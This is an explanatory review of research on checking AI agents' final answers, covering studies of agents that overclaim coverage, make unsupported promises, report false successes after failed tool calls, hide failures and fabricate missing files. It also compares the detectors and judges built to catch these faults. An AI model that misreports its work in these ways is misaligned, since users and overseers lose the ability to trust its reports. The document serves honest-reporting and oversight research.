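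The tool may also return only part of the data. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) describe an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and an agent that then reports on "the records". The call succeeded, so even the trace may look normal. They confirmed 91 failures in which a call to a scientific tool seemed to work but returned incomplete or distorted information, or the agent misread what it returned. Incompleteness was the most common problem, with 28 of the 134 issues they counted. They deliberately looked for likely failures, so these numbers don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They also noticed that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might have been cut short.

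An answer-only checker can at least determine whether the answer states its scope. If the assistant had written "I searched your current account and your Visa card", the user might have remembered the other card. The checker should ask whether the answer contains a list and whether it says where the agent looked, which it can answer from the text, instead of asking whether the answer covers every subscription. This helps only if the agent describes its search honestly.

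### Claims to have covered everything

Agents often say they have covered everything when they haven't. The best evidence comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Each task had between 100 and 519 files, and all the files together fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review. Nothing in the tasks was broken, so an agent that skipped files could have read them.

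The researchers used the trace to measure what each agent had read. They counted a file as covered if even one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's tool results, including those of any subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent can start. By this generous standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A judge then compared the final answer and any saved report with the list of covered files. Each task also contained planted defects, such as an alarm that someone had disabled, to test whether the skipped files mattered:

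| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Among the incomplete runs, 52.8% of answers falsely claimed a full review and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. Together these make up the 80% that other papers quote. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it when discussing agents that misreport their own checking. About a third of the answers in that 80% only omit the gap, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of agents that skip files claim to have read them all.

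A reader of the answer needs to know how often a claim of full coverage is false. Smyth and colleagues don't report that rate directly, but their counts set a lower limit for these tasks. There were 409 false claims of a full review and 366 runs in which the agent covered every file. Even if all 366 of those answers claimed a full review, 409 of the 775 claims, or 53%, would be false.

A reader can't identify the false claims from their wording. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of a payments service, "not a sample", but had opened 175. On the same task, Claude Fable 5 correctly reported covering all 221. On the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 said that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening one. GPT-5.6-sol also said that it had read all 240. It had opened every file but received only 57% of the lines, so an agent can overstate what it read even when it has opened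 every file.

Some answers mislead without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. Compiling a file checks that the code is valid but doesn't show the agent what the file contains. A checker that sees only the answer can notice that "compiled", "cross-checked" and "evaluated" don't mean "read", and ask the agent what it did. It can't tell from the answer how many files the agent skipped.

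The agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects (76.8%), but their users knew the review was unfinished. In one such answer, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones the main gap. A coverage score that counts only work reported as finished would rank this answer below a false claim to have read all 240. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may likewise reward convincing summaries over honest ones, but they didn't test this.

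Getting agents to complete more reviews doesn't make them more honest about the ones they leave incomplete. In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade subagents, with 600 runs in each condition. Requiring subagents cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of these that hid or denied the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users were still better off overall, since answers that hid or denied a gap fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%.

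These rates probably overstate how often agents do this in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The labels seem reliable, since the judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same label every time in 91% of cases. Most of its disagreements were over whether an answer had claimed a full review or just not mentioned the gap. But the judge had a list of the files covered, which a user reading "I read all 240 files" does not have.

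## Claims the answer gives no support for

In the subscription example, the assistant promised a refund within five days and didn't say what the promise was based on. Nothing else in the answer contradicts the promise, and the user never asked about a refund, so a checker that looks only for contradictions and missing parts would pass it. A checker can object that the promise has no support, but "no support" could mean several things, and the text alone can establish only the weakest of them.

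### Three verdicts on the refund promise

There are three possible objections to an agent's promise that a refund will arrive within five days. The promise may be false, the agent may have read nothing during the run that supports it, or the answer may give no source or reasoning for it.

Each verdict needs different material. To show that the promise is false, the checker needs the provider's terms and records. To show that the agent had no evidence, it needs the trace. The text is always enough to show that the answer gives no visible support. The three verdicts can combine in several ways:

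| What happened | Is the promise false? | Did the agent lack evidence? | Does the answer lack visible support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan ended, and the agent had read the five-day terms but didn't mention them | No | No | Yes |
| The plan ended, and the agent guessed five days correctly | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cancellation failed, and the agent never looked up the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The plan ended, and the agent cited a help page that says five days but that it never opened | No | Yes | No |
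| The plan ended, and the agent cited a stored copy of the terms, but refunds now take ten days | Yes | No | No |

The user reads the same sentence in the top three rows. A checker that calls the promise false because it has no source would be right in only one of those three cases.

Researchers who give the checker some evidence usually judge whether that evidence supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. Yu and colleagues label each claim as entailed by the retrieved documents, contradicted by them, or baseless, which means neither. In their example, an answer about a free trial adds that the trial includes priority email support. The documents don't mention email support, so the claim is baseless, even though the company may well offer it.

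In practice, too, an answer can be true without being supported. *Sufficient Context* (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. Models often answered correctly even though the documents didn't contain enough information. They also often invented answers when the documents contained the information they needed.

People can miss unsupported claims even when they have the documents. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of RAG answers in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. The original annotators marked 86 passages in a sample of 408 answers. Yu and colleagues report that a second round, with two independent annotators per answer, raised the count to 865.

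### Signals in the text

Five features of an answer can suggest that a claim lacks support. They vary a lot in how much they prove.

The most common unsupported claim is one with no source or derivation. The user can't check it from the answer, but the agent may still have had good grounds for it. The five prices also lack a source, so a checker that flagged every unsourced claim would flag nearly every answer. It would be more useful to ask for a source only when the user is likely to act on the claim. The refund promise is such a claim, because the user might spend the money before it arrives. If the answer names a source, someone still has to open it to see whether it supports the claim.

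A specific name or figure that nothing in the conversation introduces can also be a warning. The signal is weak for anything a tool could have supplied, because tools are meant to bring in new facts, but much stronger for details that only the user could supply. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a user who wants to fly to Sydney and later names Melbourne as the departure city, but gives no date. They count any date the agent fills in as ungrounded, even if it is the one the user had in mind. If the agent then writes "I booked 26 March, as you asked" in its final answer, a checker can refute "as you asked" from the conversation alone.

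Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested how well a trained judge finds such invented details. The judge read the dialogue and the tool call. Its AUROC was 0.92 on tasks like those in its training data and 0.88 on a different set. With a second agent model, the figures were 0.90 and 0.63, so the judge's performance doesn't always carry over to new tasks. An answer-only checker would do worse whenever the agent leaves the invented value out of its reply.

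A checker can also look for certainty that goes beyond the stated grounds. If the assistant had written "The help page says refunds usually take five days, so yours will arrive by Friday", the checker could see the mistake in going from "usually" to "will". The original answer gives no grounds for its promise, so the checker has nothing to compare the certainty with. A confident tone by itself reveals little, and even the probabilities a model assigns to its own words are a poor guide. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested the average of these probabilities as a detector on six sets of answers. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 for the main model they studied, which is close to guessing.

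Some citations have an impossible form. For example, the last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN is a check digit, chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a multiple of 10. The sum for 978-0-306-40615-7 is 100, so the number is valid. If the last digit were 3, the sum would be 96, and no book could have that number. A failed test proves that the citation is wrong as written, although the number may have been miscopied and the book may exist. Passing proves much less, because about one in ten made-up numbers will pass by chance, and a real ISBN can belong to a book that doesn't support the claim.

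The last signal is that a claim conflicts with what the checker already knows. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer names Norway as the host of the 1948 Winter Olympics. The judge corrects the location to St. Moritz, Switzerland, and scores the answer 1 out of 10.

That works because the fact is public and hasn't changed since 1948. It wouldn't work for this user's cloud storage bill, which no model has seen in training. With recent data, the judge may even reject a correct claim, such as the video service's price of $15.49, because it remembers the old price of $13.99. Similarly, Yu and colleagues have their judge rely on the retrieved documents because subscription details vary between plans and change over time.

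Agents call tools mostly to get information that the model doesn't already have, such as an account balance, the contents of a file or today's prices. The judge's own knowledge is therefore least useful for checking the claims that depend most on those tools. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also have learned the same falsehoods, and so accept the agent's mistakes.

### Asking the model again

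Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. This assumes that learned facts will stay the same across answers, while invented ones will vary. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, measures how far other samples from the same model contradict an answer.

Semantic entropy, which became well known through a 2024 paper in *Nature*, groups the samples by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Two samples go in the same group if each entails the other, so "five days" and "5 days" count as one answer. If p_c is the share of samples in group c, the entropy is:

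H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose someone asks a model ten times how long the music provider takes to pay a refund. Six of the replies say five days, three say three days and one says two weeks. With natural logarithms, the entropy is:

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and log 10, or about 2.30, if all ten were different. A checker flags answers whose entropy is above some cut-off.

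Resampling needs access to the model that wrote the answer, which a checker with only the text doesn't have. With an agent, it is also unclear what to run again. Repeating the whole task could cancel a second plan. Asking only for the video service's price without the account lookup would make the model guess, and ten different guesses would make a correct, well-supported price look doubtful. The checker could keep the tool results and regenerate only the final message, but then it already has the trace and could compare the answer with that directly.

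More fundamentally, resampling measures whether the model's answers are stable, so it misses an error that the model makes every time. If the model learned outdated refund terms in training, it might answer "five days" all ten times, and the entropy would be 0. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found this problem in tool calls, where the agent invented missing details so consistently that the samples tended to fall into a single group. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 on tasks like those in the training data and 0.46 on the different set, where it did no better than guessing. The trained judge did much better on the same agent, although its test also included runs in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool.

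One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detectors measures how much a model's internal activity varies across ten samples, and treats variation as a sign of error. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular myth, its AUROC was 0.27, so it usually rated false answers as less likely to be wrong than true ones. The researchers attribute this to the model repeating myths with confidence.

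SelfCheckGPT also did poorly in their tests, with an AUROC of 0.54 on RAGTruth and an average of 0.56 across 12 models on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. It did better in tests by Yang and colleagues on four sets of quiz, science, search and reading questions, averaging 0.67 on answers from one small model and 0.73 on answers from another. Semantic entropy averaged 0.73 and 0.75 for the same two models. Resampling may be more useful on questions like these, where a model that lacks the answer can produce many plausible guesses.

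### Newer versions of the idea

Some later methods combine resampling with data from inside the model. HaMI, from 2025, trains a classifier on the model's internal states across several sampled responses. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, it had an AUROC of 0.87 on HaluBench but only 0.46 on RAGTruth. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh propose a method that doesn't need extra samples. It trains a small add-on that uses the agent's internal states during a tool call to identify details the user never gave. Its AUROC was 0.97 on familiar tasks and 0.93 on the different set. Someone who has only the text can't use either method.

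Yang and colleagues resample the judge instead, so they don't need the original model. Given one question and one answer, the judge starts from five general headings (factual, logical, semantic, temporal and social) and writes its own criteria and weights for the case. It then scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion and takes the weighted average. For the Olympics answer, it gave factual grounding 60% of the weight and split the rest between two other criteria. Yang and colleagues run the whole process five times and average the scores.

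This judge's average AUROC was 0.88 on one small model's answers and 0.90 on the other's, well above the resampling methods' scores. It also worked on answers from models it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on one model's answers scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on quiz answers from seven models.

Training produced most of the gain, raising the judge's score on the quiz questions from 0.67 to 0.86. Repeating the judgment added little, since a single run already reached 0.85. During training, the judge received a higher reward the closer its score for an answer came to a score based on how similar that answer was to a known correct one.

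The tests used the same kind of similarity score to decide which answers were right, which may have inflated the judge's results. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested it with verdicts from another language model instead, it still beat SelfCheckGPT on the quiz questions, 0.80 to 0.71. The bigger problem for checking agents is that all these questions have known answers to learn from, and learning which quiz answers are likely to be right doesn't help a judge work out what one user pays for cloud storage.

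### Detectors that barely use the evidence

A detector that receives the evidence should do better than one that reads only the answer. But a high score doesn't show that the detector compared the answer with the evidence, because the false answers in a test set may look different from the true ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a severe version of this problem. In four of their six test sets, the text given to the detector included both a correct and a false answer. They built a control that only measures how many words the false answer shares with the correct one. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of these four sets. Nobody could use the control as a detector because it needs the correct answer, but it shows how much the wording reveals. Their own detector scored 0.96 on HaluEval. When the model wrote its own responses instead, the detector's score fell to 0.62.

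Magata and Shimomura tested this more directly in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They studied probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity as it reads a finished answer. Developers often present these probes as a way to check whether an answer is grounded in retrieved documents. Magata and Shimomura ran them with the answer alone, with the question and answer, and with the question, documents and answer together.

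On a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe with access to everything scored 0.97 on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of faulty answers in the set. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of the full probe's gain over that baseline. If half the answers were faulty, for example, guessing would score 0.50 and the full probe would gain 0.47. The answer-only probe would gain 0.38, for a score of about 0.88.

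The result depended on how the false answers were made. The answer-only probe did almost as well as the full one on a set where Gemini 2.5 Flash had written false answers to match existing true ones, but it did much worse on TruthfulQA, whose answers people wrote. Magata and Shimomura also checked for technical leaks by shuffling the labels and replacing the answers with hashed versions, and concluded that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers.

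A high answer-only score mostly shows that the true and false answers in the set are easy to tell apart by their wording, so it is not evidence that answer-only checks work well. Part of the score may come from real knowledge, since a model that reads "Norway" after a question about the 1948 Olympics may detect an error. But in ordinary use, one agent writes both its correct and incorrect answers in the same style. When the agent misread $18.49 as $15.49 in the earlier example, the wording of its answer did not reveal the error.

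A better test would use each answer twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that doesn't. A detector that uses only the answer has to give both copies the same score, so it can't do better than chance. Any accuracy above chance must come from using the evidence.

### Errors defined by what the tool returned

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, used such pairs to repair a test set for answers that agents write after calling a tool. The set has 48,741 examples, 11,606 of them for testing. For most examples, the researchers took a correct dialogue and introduced a single error by changing either the answer or the tool's output. They also collected 9,163 natural replies from four small models. Ten people reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type.

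In the early version, a detector could have scored well without looking at the tool's output, because the text contained many clues. One type of error is offering to do something that no available tool can do, and 99% of these examples ended with a sentence starting "Would you like". Answers with added material were also longer than correct ones, and answers with omissions were shorter. Ivanov and colleagues reworded the offers and gave some correct answers similar endings. To address the differences in length, they added copies with the same answer but different evidence, so that a long answer became fully supported or a short one became complete.

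The finished set has one label for correct answers and four for errors. The table gives F1 scores for two detectors. Kimi 2.6 is a large model that worked from instructions alone, and Qwen3.5-2B is a small model trained on ToolHACE. Both had access to the tool's output.

| Label | Meaning | Kimi 2.6 | Qwen3.5-2B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches the tool's output and covers the request | 0.77 | 0.98 |
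| Answer mismatch | The answer contradicts the output | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds something the output doesn't support | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Undergeneration | The answer omits something relevant from the output | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Missing tool | The answer refers to an action that no available tool can carry out | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Even when given the evidence, a large model that hadn't trained on this task made many mistakes. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as that model or slightly worse on most types of error, and GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.38 on omissions. The small model did far better after training on ToolHACE, but that is partly because its training and test examples came from the same process. It averaged 0.79 at marking the exact words that were wrong, while the same model trained on other collections of errors averaged between 0.34 and 0.47. Ivanov and colleagues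 don't report how well a detector does on the repaired set when it sees only the answer, so some of the high scores may still come from clues in the wording.

"Correct" in this table means only that the answer agrees with the tool's output. In one of the paper's examples, a tool converts a print colour into red, green and blue values and returns 184, 147 and 115. The usual simple formula gives 184, 138 and 92. The tool may not be wrong, since other conversion methods give other values. But a checker that did the calculation itself might reject an answer that ToolHACE counts as correct.

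Three of the four error types can't be labelled without the tool's output. In a weather report, "This is typical for the region during summer" is overgeneration only if the tool didn't return that sentence. Identifying a mismatch requires the original value. An omission counts as undergeneration only if the tool returned the missing item, so even the blank renewal date might not qualify. These three types made up 77% of the errors in the natural replies that Ivanov and colleagues' judges found faulty.

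The missing-tool type, as the paper defines it, is the exception, because a checker could identify it without knowing what any tool returned. A list of the agent's tools would be enough to show that the agent can't book a restaurant it offers to book. The conversation rarely includes such a list, though a user may know what the assistant can do. The instructions for the judges are broader than the definition and also cover invented facts, such as names and amounts that don't appear in the tool's output. A checker needs that output to label invented facts.

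## Claims that the task is done

If a subscription assistant says it cancelled a duplicate music plan, its message would read the same whether or not the cancellation worked, so a checker needs the trace or the environment state to confirm the claim.

### What it takes to confirm a "done"

Sometimes the trace is enough to show that a claim of completion is false. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs with planted faults, a user asks an agent to email a meeting agenda to all participants. The mail server times out and the tool returns the status "failed", but the agent writes that it has sent the email to everyone. A reader of the trace can see the failure, but the user sees only the reply and has no reason to send the email again.

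The trace can also be misleading. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests browser agents on websites that the researchers altered. In one run, Gemini-3.1-Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success code and declared the task finished without checking the order. The trace shows a request followed by a success code, as it would if the return had gone through, so a checker would have to look at the order itself.

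An agent can do real work and still misreport what the work achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the change the developer had asked for never reached the right one. Another agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" after uploading a fix. The health check was real, but it was of the previous version.

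Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that coding agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 4% misreported the action itself, as when an agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip but had only imported the code for one of them. A checker that only confirms the agent took the actions it describes would therefore miss most of these errors. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't fully support. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, so results may differ for other users' agents.

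### Sorting failed runs by their last message

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success in two collections of agent runs and tested whether automated checkers could detect it. The larger collection comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, a program compares the state of the environment with the state a correct run would produce. The collection contains 9,876 runs from eight model families, of which 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed.

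Advani then sorted the failed runs by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed" counted as admissions that the task was unfinished. The 616 failed runs with a claim and no admission were labeled false successes, and the 753 with an admission and no claim were labeled honest failures. The other 361 had both kinds of phrase or neither and were left unclassified. A human reviewer checked 200 of the sorted runs and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

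False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its reasoning usually explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. Across domains, the share was 47% in the shop, 45% at the airline and 3% at the telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This might discourage false claims, but Advani treats the idea as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such checks and it had only 15 false successes.

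The smaller collection comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. The agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so the labels don't depend on how it words its answer. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Those percentages are shares of failed runs, and the share of "done" claims that are false can be quite different. In tau2-bench, if all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of completion, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. The true share is higher if some successful runs ended without that claim. In AppWorld, the agents in Advani's sample wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those claims were false.

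### Judges that read the whole run

Advani asked five language models to judge 295 tau2-bench runs, divided about equally among true successes, false successes and honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in every condition, but none of its AUROCs for separating false successes from true ones was far above the 0.5 of guessing:

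| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 |
| The whole run and a checklist | 0.576 |
| The whole run, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| The user's requests and the tool calls and results | 0.605 |
| The whole run and the benchmark's official description of the task | 0.632 |
| The run without the agent's last message | 0.640 |

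Claude did best when it couldn't see the agent's last message, which suggests that the message's confidence misled it. But the comparison used only about 200 runs, so the difference could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 also did slightly worse without the message.

Advani also compared false successes with honest failures, and every judge rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed. The AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.30. The paper describes them as anti-correlated with the truth, which is too strong, because every run in this comparison had failed and a perfect judge would give both groups the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. An admission of failure is also good evidence that a run failed, so a judge should take it into account. The low AUROCs do show that judges were more lenient with agents that hid a failure than with agents that admitted one.

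The same problem affects the AppWorld test, in which three judges read lists of the agent's calls and reached an AUROC of 0.54 at best. The test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures and included no successful runs, so it can't show whether the judges would recognise a failed run. Advani nevertheless presents the result as further evidence that judges fail.

The tau2-bench result is sounder, but it may not apply to newer judges or to other kinds of work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra coding agents' reports along with the earlier records of each run. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were right. With instructions based on errors the researchers had already seen, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were right. The researchers excluded claims that the records couldn't settle, which made the test easier than checking every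 claim in a report.

### A classifier that counts words

Advani's strongest result for answer-only checking comes from a much simpler method, a classifier that counts the words and two-word phrases in the agent's last message and gives more weight to those that appear in few messages. It learns from labelled examples which terms are more common in false successes than in true ones. It has no access to the database and takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

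Advani tested two classifiers of this kind, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For comparison, the tests also included DeBERTa, a small language model trained on the same examples. The figures are AUROCs:

| Runs used for testing | Logistic regression | XGBoost | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| A model family not seen in training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
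| Tasks not seen in training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| A domain not seen in training (airline or shop) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

On new tasks in familiar domains, a classifier that counted the words of one message worked better than a language model that read the whole run. If the result is sound, a company could use such a classifier, at almost no cost, to choose which runs to review.

For example, a company might have staff review the most suspicious 10% of runs. According to Advani, XGBoost would catch 72% of the false successes, and half its flags would be right. Among 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, that is about 50 correct flags and 50 false alarms. The best judge caught 13% of the false successes at the same flag rate, and 58% of its flags were right.

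These two results aren't directly comparable, because the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. A judge that flags 10% of runs when 45% are false successes can catch at most 22% of them. If the judge kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on the 1,000 runs in the example, it would flag about 9 of the 70 false successes and about 70 sound runs. Only about one flag in nine would be right, so the classifier still performs much better.

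The classifier's figures probably don't apply to new tasks, though. The recall and precision that Advani reports at three flag rates imply an AUROC of at least about 0.91, well above the 0.825 that XGBoost achieved on unseen tasks. The reported figures seem to come from a random sample, in which the classifier had already seen other attempts at the same tasks. On new tasks it would probably catch fewer than 72%.

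### Does the classifier detect failure?

Advani's labels may make the classifier look better than it is. A run counted as a false success only if it ended with a completion phrase and without admitting failure. Successful runs didn't have to meet this condition, so some may have ended with a question or a correct refusal. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups partly by recognising the phrases used to define one of them. XGBoost relied most on the features "has been", "successfully", "been successfully" and "refund of".

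A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a classifier checks only whether a message fits the pattern that defines a false success. Every false success fits it. If a share s of the true successes also fit it, those pairs are ties, which count as half, and the classifier wins all the others:

AUROC = (1 − s) × 1 + s × 0.5 = 1 − s/2

If 60% of true successes fit the pattern, the AUROC is 0.70. If 34% do, it is 0.83, about the same as the real classifiers achieved on new tasks, even though this classifier uses no information about whether a task failed. Advani doesn't report the actual percentage.

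Advani was aware of the risk and gives three controls. Removing the 30 most important features lowered XGBoost's AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. However, this left more than 1,800 other features that the classifier had used, many of which could reflect the same way of speaking.

In the second control, a classifier trained on everything except the last message had an AUROC of 0.924. This shows that the rest of the run contains useful information, but the test used a random sample, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents often fail. It also read the tool results, so it wasn't an answer-only check.

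The third control is AppWorld, where the labels come from the status field and the classifier uses only the sequence of calls, so the wording of the labels can't overlap with the features. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.953 on new tasks. But it was separating false claims of success from failures the agent admitted. A user who has just read "done" has a different problem, which is to tell a false claim of success from a true one.

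A better control than any of the three would compare the 616 false successes only with successful runs whose last messages also fit the pattern. The phrases that define the label would then appear in both groups, so any remaining accuracy would have to come from something else.

The results across domains suggest that the classifier relies heavily on vocabulary specific to its training domain. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the AUROC to 0.83 for logistic regression but lowered it to 0.54 for XGBoost. Language also changes over time, and a classifier trained on runs from 2024 had an AUROC of 0.73 on newer ones. A company would therefore need labelled examples from its own agent, and would have to check the environment state to label them.

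Advani also changed the wording directly, using GPT-4o to rewrite the last message of 50 runs in which the agent had admitted failure. The new messages confidently reported success, while the tool calls stayed the same. In one, an agent that couldn't process a refund now promised the money within 3–5 business days. XGBoost flagged 10 of the 50 runs, although all of them were now false successes that a good detector should have flagged.

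The paper reports that the classifier was fooled in 20% of cases, similar to the judges' 24%, but that 20% is these 10 flags, which were correct. The classifier missed the other 40 cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 rewritten runs, presumably from failure to success, which would mean each kept the right verdict on the other 34. This suggests that the judges weren't relying on the last message alone, and that the classifier may do poorly when an agent's style changes.

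Together, the tests show that wording can help decide which runs to review first, at least when the agent and its tasks stay similar, but not how much of that help comes from real signs of failure. Even a good ranking of runs can't confirm that the agent cancelled a particular music plan.

### Reports after a tool has failed

Experimenters can also make a tool fail on purpose and see what the agent says. They then know that any report of success is false.

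In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which the agent lacks something it needs, such as an attachment or a successful test run. Each model saw the user's request and the tool's failure, then wrote an answer. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, giving 3,600 responses. The baseline set asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second set also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed. The third required an answer with four headings: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

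| Result | Baseline | Told to be transparent | Four-part form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a success that didn't happen | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Made up details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

Most of the false claims came from two kinds of prompt. In the first three models tested, the baseline rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and it was also high when the user asked the agent to hide the failure. It was close to zero when the prompt was neutral, or when the user only said that the task was urgent or that they expected a certain answer. So the 22.8% figure mainly reflects how often the benchmark applies those two kinds of pressure, and it fits the finding in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that agents usually react to plain errors.

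The form seems to help, although the researchers can't say which part of it helps. The benchmark also has no tasks in which the tools work, so it can't be used to detect an agent that always reports failure. The form makes it obvious to an answer-only checker when an agent offers no evidence, but the agent fills in the evidence field itself and could write something false there.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* found much higher rates with ordinary requests. It gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a total of 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer admitted the problem:

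| What went wrong | Average share of answers that concealed it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the information | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file didn't exist online | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

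In the third case, the figure covers only answers in which the agent used the similar file without saying so. In the two download tasks, agents sometimes made up the missing document and saved it under the requested name. They did this in 22% of runs when they lacked a download tool and in 45% when the file didn't exist. A user therefore couldn't verify the download just by checking that the file was there. GPT-5 often created such files too, but usually labelled them as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest.

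The required answer format also affected how often agents concealed failures. Many of the reading tasks told the agent to pick an option or return only a data structure. Without that requirement, the share of concealed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for a third. The forced-choice result in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark is consistent with this. An agent that may answer only A, B or C cannot report that it couldn't open the file. A company that wants to catch failures from the text should therefore include a "could not complete" option.

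Telling these three models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still concealed between 25% and 50% of failures, compared with 9.3% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a similar instruction. The models and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are more honest. GPT-5 was also the only judge, although the categories it had to apply were simple.

### What a "done" is worth

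Some agents report success almost regardless of what happened. Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so Advani left them out. In the altered browser tasks, four of six text-based agents declared 99% to 100% of their runs complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

An agent that falsely reports success may not be trying to deceive anyone. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical environments, found that some agents reported success after making no progress. These agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a standard way to stop. The study's results don't show which, and a user couldn't tell from the report either.

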